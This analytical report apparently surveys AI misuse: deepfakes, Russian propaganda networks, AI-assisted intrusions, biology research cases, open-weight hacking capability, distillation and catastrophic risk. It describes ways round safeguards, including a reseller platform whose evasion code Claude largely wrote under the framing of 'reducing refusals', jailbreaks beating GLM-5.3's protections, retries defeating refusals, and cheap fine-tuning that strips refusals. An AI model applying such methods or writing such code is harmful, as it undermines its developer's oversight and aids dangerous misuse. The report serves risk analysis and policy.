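The Llama, Grok and Claude figures are Epoch AI's estimates from mid-2025. It labels both Claude estimates speculative, and its range for Opus 4 is 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so that model's training compute may be above or below 10^26. Estimates like these are often off by a factor of two. For example, Epoch AI puts Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26, but its separate estimate of 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips gives only 2.6 × 10^26 if the chips ran at 30% of their top speed. Errors of this size hardly affect the comparison when the models' training compute differs by a factor of thousands.

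The compute figures for Grok describe its language model, but an image model generated the pictures that spread on X. xAI has not published the image model's compute. As of mid-2025, Epoch AI had found no image model above 10^25 FLOP, so the system behind the largest counted burst of sexual deepfakes probably exceeded that threshold only because of its language model, which did not generate the images.

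### Which laws use which threshold

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The developer can contest that presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk. The Commission's guidance also treats 10^23 operations as a rough sign that a model generating text, speech, images or video counts as general-purpose, which brings lighter duties.

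American rules set a higher compute threshold. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used the same threshold, with a separate one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A voluntary White House framework that doesn't depend on compute reviews certain closed frontier models for cyber risk but reportedly does not yet cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

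On the estimates above, Stable Diffusion 1, GPT-J and Tortoise fall below all of these thresholds. The models used in the intrusion cases are probably above the European threshold, and some may be above the American one.

A training-compute threshold low enough to cover an image generator like Stable Diffusion would also cover many other models. By 2024 Epoch AI had listed 81 models above 10^23 FLOP, up from 11 in 2020. Models are also starting to pass the higher threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Grok-3 was the first known to do so, in February 2025, and Epoch AI projected about 30 by the start of 2027.

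### Why "good enough" matters for images and less for intrusions

Sexual images and intrusions are at opposite ends of the compute table because a better model helps more with intrusions. A fake nude only has to be good enough for its purpose, so image models soon reach a performance ceiling, while an intruder has to beat defences that keep improving. Intrusion resembles what Pilz and colleagues call zero-sum competition, in which even a small lead can bring a large reward, as when a trading program reacts slightly faster than its rivals.

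Photographic realism is now close to such a ceiling. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, American adults recognise images from early Midjourney models as AI-made about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time. Guessing would give about 50%, so further gains in realism can fool few more people. In an online game that collected about 287,000 judgements, players told real pictures from artificial ones 62% of the time (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*).

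Abusers often don't need a fake to pass as real. Everyone who saw Grok's pictures on X could see that Grok's account had posted them, and the pictures still humiliated the women in them. Image generators were therefore good enough for abusers well before fakes became hard to spot. This would explain why Stable Diffusion 1.5 stayed so popular after much better generators became available.

Each task has its own ceiling. Image models that were good enough for still pictures could not make convincing videos, and offenders took up the new open video models as soon as they appeared in 2025. A new ability like this briefly makes the most capable models matter again, until a cheap or open model is good enough for the task.

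A slightly worse image model still produces a usable picture, but an intrusion is a chain of steps, and failing at one can block all the later ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, describes a test on a simulated company network. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in the tests, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. An agent that stalls a third of the way through may not get anything worth stealing.

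Timing also matters more for intrusions than for fake nudes. AISI found that the leading open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, and in October Epoch AI put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months. Defenders can use those months to find and fix flaws that the better models expose, so the same ability may be less useful to an attacker by the time an open model has it. A victim of a fake nude has no equivalent defence, and a delay of half a year barely changes the harm the picture can cause.

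However, the contrast is one of degree. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates mostly got in with stolen credentials and used familiar methods. Against a poorly defended company, a model from last year may also be good enough. Surveys by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos found no detectable rise between June and September 2026 in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident, although Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 in June. Three months is short, and such surveys would miss many attacks on organisations, but the results give no sign that each gain in capability quickly brings more harm to ordinary people.

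### CopyCop's switch from OpenAI to Llama

Writing propaganda is closer to the image end of this range. CopyCop, a covert Russian network also known as Storm-1516, runs fake news websites and has probably switched from using a company's hosted models to running open-weight models on its own servers.

*Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024), a report by the security company Recorded Future, describes the early network. Twelve connected sites, posing as American, British and French news outlets, had published more than 19,000 articles by March 2024. The operators copied stories from real outlets such as Fox News, Al Jazeera and La Croix, and had a language model translate and slant them. They sometimes published their instructions by mistake, and more than 90 articles on one site included a request to rewrite the text from a conservative position hostile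 to President Macron's policies. From these and other traces, Recorded Future judged that CopyCop was very likely using OpenAI's models.

Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) found a much larger network, with more than 300 new sites that year. The network was probably using uncensored versions of Meta's Llama 3, and several pieces of evidence suggest that it ran them on private servers. John Mark Dougan, an American in Moscow who very likely operates the sites, spoke publicly of using an uncensored Llama model. Footage from an interview with French media showed Dougan's code calling Ollama, a program for running open models. A website tied to Dougan had a login page for software for chatting with self-hosted models. The Washington Post and the US Treasury have also reported that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, paid for the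 servers.

The evidence for a particular version of Llama is weaker. One published article included model output that gave January 2023 as the model's knowledge cutoff. Recorded Future matched this to a Llama model whose training data ended in March 2023, then named the two most popular uncensored variants as the likely candidates. Models often give the wrong cutoff date, and a variant's popularity is only weak evidence that it was used.

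Dougan's stated reason for wanting a different model was political. At a Moscow event in January 2025, Dougan complained that Western models were biased and that none was very good at amplifying Russian news. Dougan also described asking the state news agency TASS for articles to retrain one. Dougan may also have wanted to avoid a ban, since OpenAI cannot cut off a network that does not use its services.

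Recorded Future thinks that switching to uncensored models has made it harder for CopyCop to publish without mistakes, because removing refusals can make a model worse at following instructions. Some articles contained generated notes that the input text was unclear. But CopyCop had also left instructions and chatbot disclaimers in its articles when it used OpenAI's models, so some of the mistakes reflect careless operators rather than a weaker model.

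The network kept growing despite the poorer writing, probably because the AI articles were mostly there to make the sites look real. A model trained with about 30 times less compute than GPT-4 was enough for this filler text. Of 35 new sites aimed at Americans, only six had carried CopyCop's original stories or been mentioned on social media. The other 29 just republished rewritten news. The material meant to spread instead included deepfakes, forged documents and staged interviews with supposed whistleblowers.

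CopyCop therefore used more than one type of model. Someone counting cases up to March 2024 would attribute its 19,000 articles to a hosted service, while someone counting from 2025 would probably attribute its output to open-weight models, though the people and the purpose were the same.

Other misusers have moved in both directions between hosted services and open models. Forum members turned from jailbroken chatbots to open models and later, in large numbers, to Claude. The hacker in Zhuhai used DeepSeek and apparently Codex for different parts of the same work. Storm-2139 stole access to a hosted image service even though free alternatives existed. The model someone used was often just the most convenient one that month, and it is weak evidence of what they would have done without it.

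### Do safeguards explain the pattern better?

People may choose whichever system is good enough for the task and puts the fewest obstacles in their way. This explanation fits more of the table than training compute or open weights alone, because it allows the choice of system to change with the task. Training compute doesn't account for most kinds of misuse, since the largest models stand out only for intrusions. Nor does the availability of open weights explain Grok's images or most of the early criminal chatbots that researchers examined, which came from hosted services.

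The best evidence that safeguards affect misuse comes from cases in which the safeguards changed and little else did. The number of images Grok made fell sharply after X began charging for them, although the model and the way X hosted it had not changed. Stability AI's filtered Stable Diffusion 2 was as open as its predecessor, but its users made sexual and non-sexual variants in a ratio less than half as high.

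The developers of Stable Diffusion 1 knew that it needed more safeguards than it had. CompVis warned in its model card that the training data contained adult material and that the model was "not fit for product use without additional safety mechanisms". The card's list of misuses, adapted from another model's, includes impersonating people without their consent and showing sexual content to people who have not agreed to see it. The list does not include making sexual images of people without their consent.

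Safeguards are hard to separate from openness, because a downloaded model has no server-side protections. Tse and colleagues add that once one person has stripped the safeguards from an open model, anyone can use the altered copy without the skill needed to make it. Much of the apparent effect of open weights may therefore be an effect of missing safeguards. Open models also tend to use less training compute. In data up to 2024, Epoch AI found that almost half of the large models it tracked had downloadable weights, but that most of these had taken between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP to train, far less than the largest closed ones. Because open weights, missing safeguards and low compute so often occur together, the nine cases in the table are too few to separate their effects.

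The ten open video families that Kamachee and colleagues studied were all downloadable, but people used them very differently. Mochi 1 accounted for 13.6% of the non-sexual models on Civitai and its archive but only 0.7% of the sexual ones, whereas Wan's share was 1.5 times as large among sexual models as among the others. Open weights alone cannot explain that difference. Safeguards do not obviously explain it either, since Wan led despite Alibaba's data filter. Video quality and ease of retraining probably mattered more.

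Weak safeguards also don't explain the timing of the surge on X, which followed publicity rather than a change in Grok's protections. Claude fits this explanation least well, because Anthropic used refusal training, filters, account bans and investigators, yet its models still appear in most of the documented intrusions. This may be partly because safeguards work less well against hacking in particular, since an attacker's requests can look exactly like those of a hired security tester, and partly because no unguarded model was good enough at hacking in 2025. Well-guarded models may also look worse than they are, because their developers report more of the misuse.

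This explanation also risks being circular, because anyone can defend it by calling a service's safeguards weak after people have misused the service. A fair test has to measure the safeguards first, as Consumer Reports did for voice cloning, and then see where misuse occurs.

The latest open-weight models make such a test possible for hacking. AISI reported that safeguards barely impeded its work with them. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but a few repeated attempts got past the refusal. A long run on the simulated network also cost less with the open models, at an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5. GLM-5.2 got as far in that network as Opus 4.5. When Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, attackers were already using Claude to break into real organisations.

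If safeguards are the main influence on which models hackers misuse, those who were satisfied with Claude at that level should now be moving to models like GLM-5.2. If most of them are still using Claude and Codex a year from now, quality, convenience or habit matters more. Stolen keys complicate the test because they make even the most expensive hosted model free to the thief. Anthropic and OpenAI also wouldn't see the move, so the evidence would have to come from attackers' seized or exposed servers, as it did for Google's "exploit_agent".

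The explanation would also be less likely if abuse surged on a service that had done well in independent tests of its safeguards, or if a large service tightened its rules and total harm did not fall because its users had gone elsewhere. Nobody has yet measured total harm for any kind of misuse in the table.

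## Biological and advanced hacking capability so far

As of early December 2026, nobody had publicly attributed a biological attack or a catastrophic cyberattack to AI. The evidence on these dangers consists of attempts that companies noticed and tests of what models can do.

### Five biological cases

In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which people had used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. It knew of no company that had published such evidence before. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic did not claim that they meant harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries.

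| Research | Who used Claude | What the safeguards blocked | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a mosquito-borne virus spread better and evade immunity | Virologists on a platform that resold access | All requests about the grant application | Later edited research documents |
| How a highly lethal bird flu adapts to mammals | One researcher hiding their location | Use of stronger models | Data analysis, study design, editing |
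| How relatives of smallpox evade immunity | A customer of another reseller | Nothing | Drafted a whole grant application |
| Animal venoms | A researcher in a state-supported programme | Very little | Helped build a catalogue and a design tool |
| Redesigned toxins | A researcher in a national programme | Very little | Helped with design and progress reports |

The mosquito-borne virus case began in May 2026, when one of Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposal was for gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute.

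Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The platform's developers knew that refusals annoyed their customers, so they had set it up to send a competitor's model any requests Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator regained access within days. The developers then changed the platform to send biology requests to more permissive models and added a test that failed if a forbidden request reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code because the developers presented the job as reducing excessive refusals.

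The filter stopped Claude from answering these requests, but the scientists may have got answers from other models. Anthropic doesn't name those models, say whether any had open weights, or report how useful their answers were. The research continued, and Claude later edited documents about it that emphasised the functions the altered virus had lost.

In the bird flu case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages over several weeks with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic places in its weakest class of models. Anthropic attributes the researcher's use of only these models to the filters on its stronger ones. The researcher's behaviour fits this explanation, because when Anthropic retired Sonnet 4, the researcher moved to Haiku 4.5 rather than a more capable model.

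Anthropic estimates that the uplift was limited and "primarily clerical", and substantially lower than a more capable model would have given. No outsider has checked this estimate, and Anthropic has an interest in showing that its filters work. The estimate is still plausible because neither model can do biology research at an expert level. The researcher's group probably also had physical samples of the virus, so it did not depend on Claude for the hardest part of the work.

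### Dual use

The other three cases mostly got past the filters because the work had an obvious peaceful purpose. One proposal aimed to weaken a virus in the smallpox family by deleting a gene that helps it evade the immune system. The same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen that ability. Opus 5, a much stronger model than the one the bird flu researcher used, wrote the application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design.

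The venom researcher wanted new painkillers and antidepressants, but the catalogue also included molecules that can paralyse. The toxin researcher asked Claude to describe a bacterial toxin and some viral proteins vaguely in progress reports. That request could be a sign of concealment, but scientists also keep unpublished work confidential for ordinary reasons.

Anthropic says the filter worked as intended in the venom and toxin cases. It designed the filter to keep novices from getting help with known biological weapons, not to judge an expert's work on new molecules. In its view, no filter can reliably infer a specialist's intentions from technical questions, so the safest way to offer help with advanced biology is through programmes that verify who the users are.

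A scientist's sincere statement that their work is peaceful is weak evidence about the programme behind it, because the scientist may not know what the work is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive science.

The five cases are also unusual. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, mostly ordinary civilian science. Anthropic sees the five cases as evidence that state-linked researchers evade its controls to do dual-use work, not that a biological attack using Claude is imminent. The cases provide little evidence about whether AI could help an untrained person make a weapon, the danger the filter was designed for, because everyone involved already had scientific training.

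Nobody could compile a similar list for open-weight models. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it was compared with. A scientist whom Claude refuses therefore has other options, although a model that blocks fewer questions doesn't necessarily answer them well.

### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

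Anthropic restricted its most capable hacking model before anyone was known to have misused it. When it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it gave access only to selected organisations that would use it to secure software, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

One of the main reasons, according to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), was Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. The model could turn a flaw into a usable tool and then combine several such tools into a complete attack. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, reports that organisations in Project Glasswing used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

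Outside testers agreed that the model was unusually capable. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index. According to notes on the review at jc-aiwiki, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

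Most of those benchmarks test whether a model can exploit a flaw that someone else has found. Attackers also need to find flaws, and almost no benchmark measures that skill cleanly. Epoch AI found a real jump in Mythos Preview's ability to exploit flaws but, because of this gap, could not establish how much better the model was at finding them.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. Its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, says that safeguards send some requests to a weaker model. Fable 5 also refuses a wide range of dual-use biology questions that earlier models would have answered. Anthropic says it added these limits as a precaution because it could no longer rule out that its models could help a skilled person with dangerous biological research.

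The public therefore waited about two months for a safeguarded model of this class. The delay before anyone could download a similar model without effective safeguards matters more for defenders.

### How far behind open-weight models are

In July, AISI reported that open models lagged closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to 10 months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. The seven-month figure comes from simulated networks, which AISI regards as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. AISI also warned that the result did not predict whether open models would repeat the recent jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

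In mid-August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen safety controls because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived", and named GLM-5.3 as one. They also quoted CAISI's finding that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

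The scores in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* are more mixed. They compare GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (detecting vulnerabilities) | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym (attack tasks completed in six hours) | 130 | 247 |

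GLM-5.3's tie with Mythos Preview on CyberGym is weak evidence that it had caught up, because Mythos Preview had already scored close to the benchmark's maximum. GLM-5.3 did much worse at building exploits, the skill that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview.

Epoch AI's estimate that open-weight models are six to seven months behind on cyber also leaves some doubt about whether GLM-5.3 has matched Mythos Preview, because the answer depends partly on which date one counts back from. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, bases the estimate on GLM-5.3, which was released in August. Counting back from the release gives January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, instead count back from late October, which gives late March or April, about when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

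Leading open models vary in hacking ability. The British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, on skills that included building exploits, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the best American models averaged 76.2%.

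The gap in general ability can be shorter. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the proprietary frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. These figures show how quickly open models catch up on broad tests, but a model can do well on those tests and still be poor at hacking. None of the estimates measures biology, and AISI cautions against applying its result to other abilities.

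Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) also compared open and closed models on military and intelligence tasks, and typically placed the open-weight models between Anthropic's Sonnet and Mythos classes. The tests included working out where a photograph was taken and writing software to guide a simulated drone, but did not cover biology or hacking.

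The gap varied greatly between these tasks. When models had to locate photographs, Mythos Preview's median error was 37 km, compared with 385 km for Kimi K3 and 384 km for Sonnet 5. When they had to sort people into categories based on simulated social media posts, Kimi K3 did about as well as Mythos 5. In the drone test, Kimi K3's software hit the target on 1.6% of launches, compared with 13% for Mythos Preview and 20% for Opus 5. Because Opus 5 beat the Mythos models in that test, the classes do not reliably rank models on every task.

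An open model can carry out some attacks without matching frontier models. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet delivered to users. With about $1,000 of computing, the model built attacks that could steal files and saved passwords from someone who just opened a web page. This was a controlled experiment with no victims, but the automated system "exploit_agent", which relied partly on frontier models, attacked real websites in a similar way.

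### Distillation

Abilities can also spread from a hosted model through distillation, without anyone releasing or stealing its weights. A developer sends many questions to a capable "teacher" model, saves the answers and trains a "student" model to imitate them. Companies routinely do this with their own models because it costs less than developing the same abilities from scratch. Anthropic calls distillation illicit when another company does it covertly and on an industrial scale, usually through fake accounts.

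The teacher model's most useful answers include its reasoning, because the student model can then learn how to work through a problem as well as the answer. Claude now gives only a summary of its reasoning, but Anthropic says several Chinese companies found ways to recover the full version. The teacher's safeguards do not carry over to the student. If the company behind the student publishes the weights, anyone can download a model with some of the teacher's capabilities and run it without the hosted service's monitoring.

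In its September report, Anthropic attributed these campaigns to companies in China:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | More than 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | More than 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | More than 12.1 million |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | More than 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | More than 400,000 |

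The totals cover very different periods. If the Alibaba-linked operators were active throughout the three months, they averaged about 1.6 million exchanges a day, roughly twice DeepSeek's rate. Anthropic says Alibaba used the material to train several versions of its Qwen models. Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own models' work, so not all the traffic was for training.

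According to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*, Anthropic told American officials in June that Alibaba-linked operators had used nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June. Anthropic does not explain why its later total is five times as large. The traffic may have grown, or investigators may have traced more of the earlier accounts to Alibaba.

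The Z.ai campaign is the case most relevant to hacking. Anthropic says that before the release of GLM-5.3, Z.ai's researchers tried to distil Fable's hacking ability but gave up because its safeguards spoiled the results. They then collected answers from another American company's leading model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them. Anthropic says they chose these models because they judged the safeguards weaker. Like the platform that served virologists, the researchers responded to strong safeguards by going to another company.

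GLM-5.3's hacking ability may therefore have come partly from a hosted frontier model, but nobody outside Z.ai can say how much. Z.ai also had its own training methods and data. Anthropic says its research found that a distilled model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied answers contain little about either, but it published no figures with that claim. If the claim is true, a company could not prevent the transfer just by blocking questions on dangerous subjects.

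#### What the accused companies and China's government have said

American officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build Kimi K3. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation, saying that the officials had no evidence and that many American companies distil Chinese models, according to CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. Some independent researchers also thought the evidence was lacking and pointed to Kimi K3's technical innovations, as Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*.

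On 9 September the ministry responded to a joint warning from several American agencies by calling distillation a common and neutral practice and threatening countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). Alibaba had not answered a request for comment on the June accusation when the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026).

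All these responses came before Anthropic published its detailed account, so they do not address the campaigns it describes. On 30 September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. A second accuser makes the claim more credible, but both accusers compete with Moonshot, and outsiders cannot inspect their logs.

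### Whether safeguards survive tampering

The safeguards that stay with a downloaded model are trained refusals and filtered training data, and their value depends on how much retraining they can withstand.

Trained refusals are easy to remove. In 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish used LoRA fine-tuning to remove nearly all refusals from the largest chat version of Meta's Llama 2, with one graphics processor and less than $200. In 2026, AISI still described refusal training as often easy to reverse. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 might resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models, but noted that anyone running the model themselves can get around its safeguards.

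Attackers may not need to retrain GLM-5.3 to get around its safeguards. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues bypassed them 64–100% of the time with simple techniques, while the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, ran the comparison, but the result still suggests that Z.ai's two-week delay did not produce strong protection.

Filtering the training data has worked better, at least for biology. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, removing text about dual-use biology from the data for some of them. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times as well as models protected by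 existing post-training methods, and did no worse on unrelated tasks.

This protection has limits. The filtered models could still use dangerous information included in the prompt, so a model connected to a search engine might find what its developer had removed. The models were also far smaller than today's leading open-weight models, which may be better at working out missing knowledge from related science. And a well-funded group could train a model on more than 300 million tokens.

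Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous the model could become by deliberately training versions of it for harm. It trained one version to be as capable as possible at threat-related biology tasks, with access to web browsing, and another at hacking challenges. Both did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that was below the company's threshold for high capability. OpenAI concluded that the release might slightly increase the biological capability available from open models but would not substantially advance it.

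That finding was reassuring because gpt-oss had limited abilities, not because its safeguards had survived. The same test on a stronger model could have a different result, and open-weight models have become much better at hacking since then. In a framework published in November 2026, Tse and colleagues advise developers to set stricter limits on dangerous capabilities for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because developers lose most other controls over open-weight models after release. Z.ai helped write that framework about three months after it released GLM-5.3.

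Filtering training data is also likely to be harder for hacking than for biology. A developer can remove many texts about dangerous viruses without making a model much worse at everyday work. But finding and exploiting a software flaw takes many of the same skills as finding and fixing one, and customers want models that are good at programming.

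## Whether the same pattern would hold for catastrophic misuse

Sexual deepfakes came mainly from open models, while the best-documented intrusions relied on frontier services. A biological attack, or a cyberattack on a country's power grid, could follow either pattern or neither. Unlike ordinary misuse, a single attack of this kind could kill thousands of people, so the short period when only one company has a dangerous model could matter as much as the years after anyone can download one.

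### The case for worrying most about later proliferation

The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, describes the argument that advanced models may eventually make it much easier to release a new pathogen or hack critical infrastructure, that enough people want to cause mass harm that some will try, and that society cannot yet reliably stop them. The usual remedy, which Toner rejects, is to keep such models from spreading. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang conclude that governments must do this by tracking advanced chips, locking down the weights of dangerous models and strengthening safeguards.

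Open release is the step they most need to prevent. Tse and colleagues note that a published model reaches everyone at once, from people who copy jailbreaks off the internet to groups with as much money and expertise as the developer. AISI says that publishing the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", because nobody can monitor or recall the copies. The risk can also grow after release, because someone may find a technique that greatly improves the hacking ability of models people already have.

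Current open models would do little to prevent catastrophic misuse. When the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, it helped with exploit development and offensive hacking without refusing, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

In biology, open models may already be close to closed ones. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that in August 2025 OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's frontier closed model on questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. Leading Chinese open models did about as well, and the best models came within five points of human experts' estimated score. But good answers to such questions don't show that a model could guide an untrained person through the laboratory work.

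### The case for worrying most about the first frontier system

Pilz and colleagues pay more attention to the first developer, because the largest investors usually reach a dangerous capability before anyone else. Defences are also likely to be weakest then, since few people outside the company know what to defend against.

Few people have access at that stage, but they may include the most dangerous ones. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) lists ways a state agency, organised criminals or a rich competitor might get around restrictions: stealing the weights, distilling a hosted model, buying access through an intermediary or using a similar foreign model. Such groups are also more likely to have the staff and equipment an attack requires. If one attack is enough to cause a catastrophe, a single capable group could matter more than a very large number of amateurs.

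In some fields, a head start may not help defenders much. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein-predicting model may not easily find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a somewhat weaker model. They want governments to watch for capabilities that heavily favour attackers and to prepare ways of restricting them.

Each side acknowledges the danger that the other emphasizes. Pilz and colleagues also warn against publishing the weights of advanced models, and Toner accepts that protecting weights could be part of a broader strategy. They disagree about which danger deserves priority, and the answer depends on quantities that nobody has measured well.

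### A worked example

The numbers in this example are purely illustrative. They show what the disagreement depends on, not how likely an attack is.

Suppose people make 100 attempts a year to use a model for a catastrophic attack. For the first nine months, the model is available only through a hosted service whose safeguards stop 95% of attempts. Someone then publishes an equally capable open model. Over the next three years, defences outside the model, such as police work and checks on laboratory orders, stop half of the attempts. The numbers that get through are:

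Hosted period: 100 × 0.75 × 0.05 = 3.75

After open release: 100 × 3 × 0.5 = 150

If each attempt that gets past the defences independently has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of n such attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999^n. This gives about 0.4% for the hosted period and 14% for the three years after open release. In the later period, 40 times as many attempts get past the defences, because the share that does so is ten times larger and the period is four times as long.

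Changing the assumptions can reverse the result:

| Scenario | Attempts that get through | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Nine months hosted, safeguards stop 95% | 3.75 | 0.4% |
| Three years open, defences stop 50% | 150 | 14% |
| Three years open, defences stop 99% | 3 | 0.3% |
| Nine months hosted, safeguards fail completely | 75 | 7% |

The two periods are equally risky when the later defences stop 98.75% of attempts, which is a demanding standard. The last row would also apply if thieves took the weights on the first day and shared them with everyone planning an attack. Early attempts might be more likely to succeed because nobody has prepared for them. If each had a 1% chance of success, the 3.75 attempts would carry a combined risk of about 4%.

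Treating the attempts as independent probably overstates the risk after open release, because every attempt relies on the same model. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model is good enough to give each attempt a 1% chance of success, and a 90% chance that it is useless. The average success rate is still 0.1%, but the risk after open release falls from 14% to about 8%. The risk in the hosted period barely changes.

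A published estimate for biology assumes far fewer attempts, each much more likely to succeed. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models the threat from individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus to cause an epidemic. Righetti starts with the number of people at various levels of scientific training, then estimates how many could make the virus, how many of those would avoid being caught, how many would try in a given year, how often an attack would cause an epidemic (about 20% of the time), and how many people would die if it did.

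Righetti estimates the risk of such an epidemic at 0.15% a year without advanced AI help. It would rise to about 1% if AI enabled another 10% of people with science and engineering degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza and helped them plan attacks, and nobody added new defences. The 90% range for the higher figure is 0.15% to 13%. Six subject experts and five highly rated forecasters reviewed the work, and their median estimates were slightly lower, at 0.1% and 0.6%.

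Dividing Righetti's annual risks by the 20% chance that an attack takes off gives less than one serious attempt a century without the AI help and about one every 20 years with it. With the periods and levels of protection from the worked example, AI would add about 0.03 percentage points of risk during the nine months of hosted access and about 1.3 points over three years of open access. Later proliferation is still the larger risk, but only because of the assumed levels of protection, which are not Righetti's.

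### How far the comparison with ordinary misuse holds

Someone who wants a fake nude needs only a photograph and a website. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that a biological attack takes materials, specialised equipment and practical skill. A cheaper or more open model removes only some of these obstacles, so the access effect should increase biological attacks less than it increased deepfakes.

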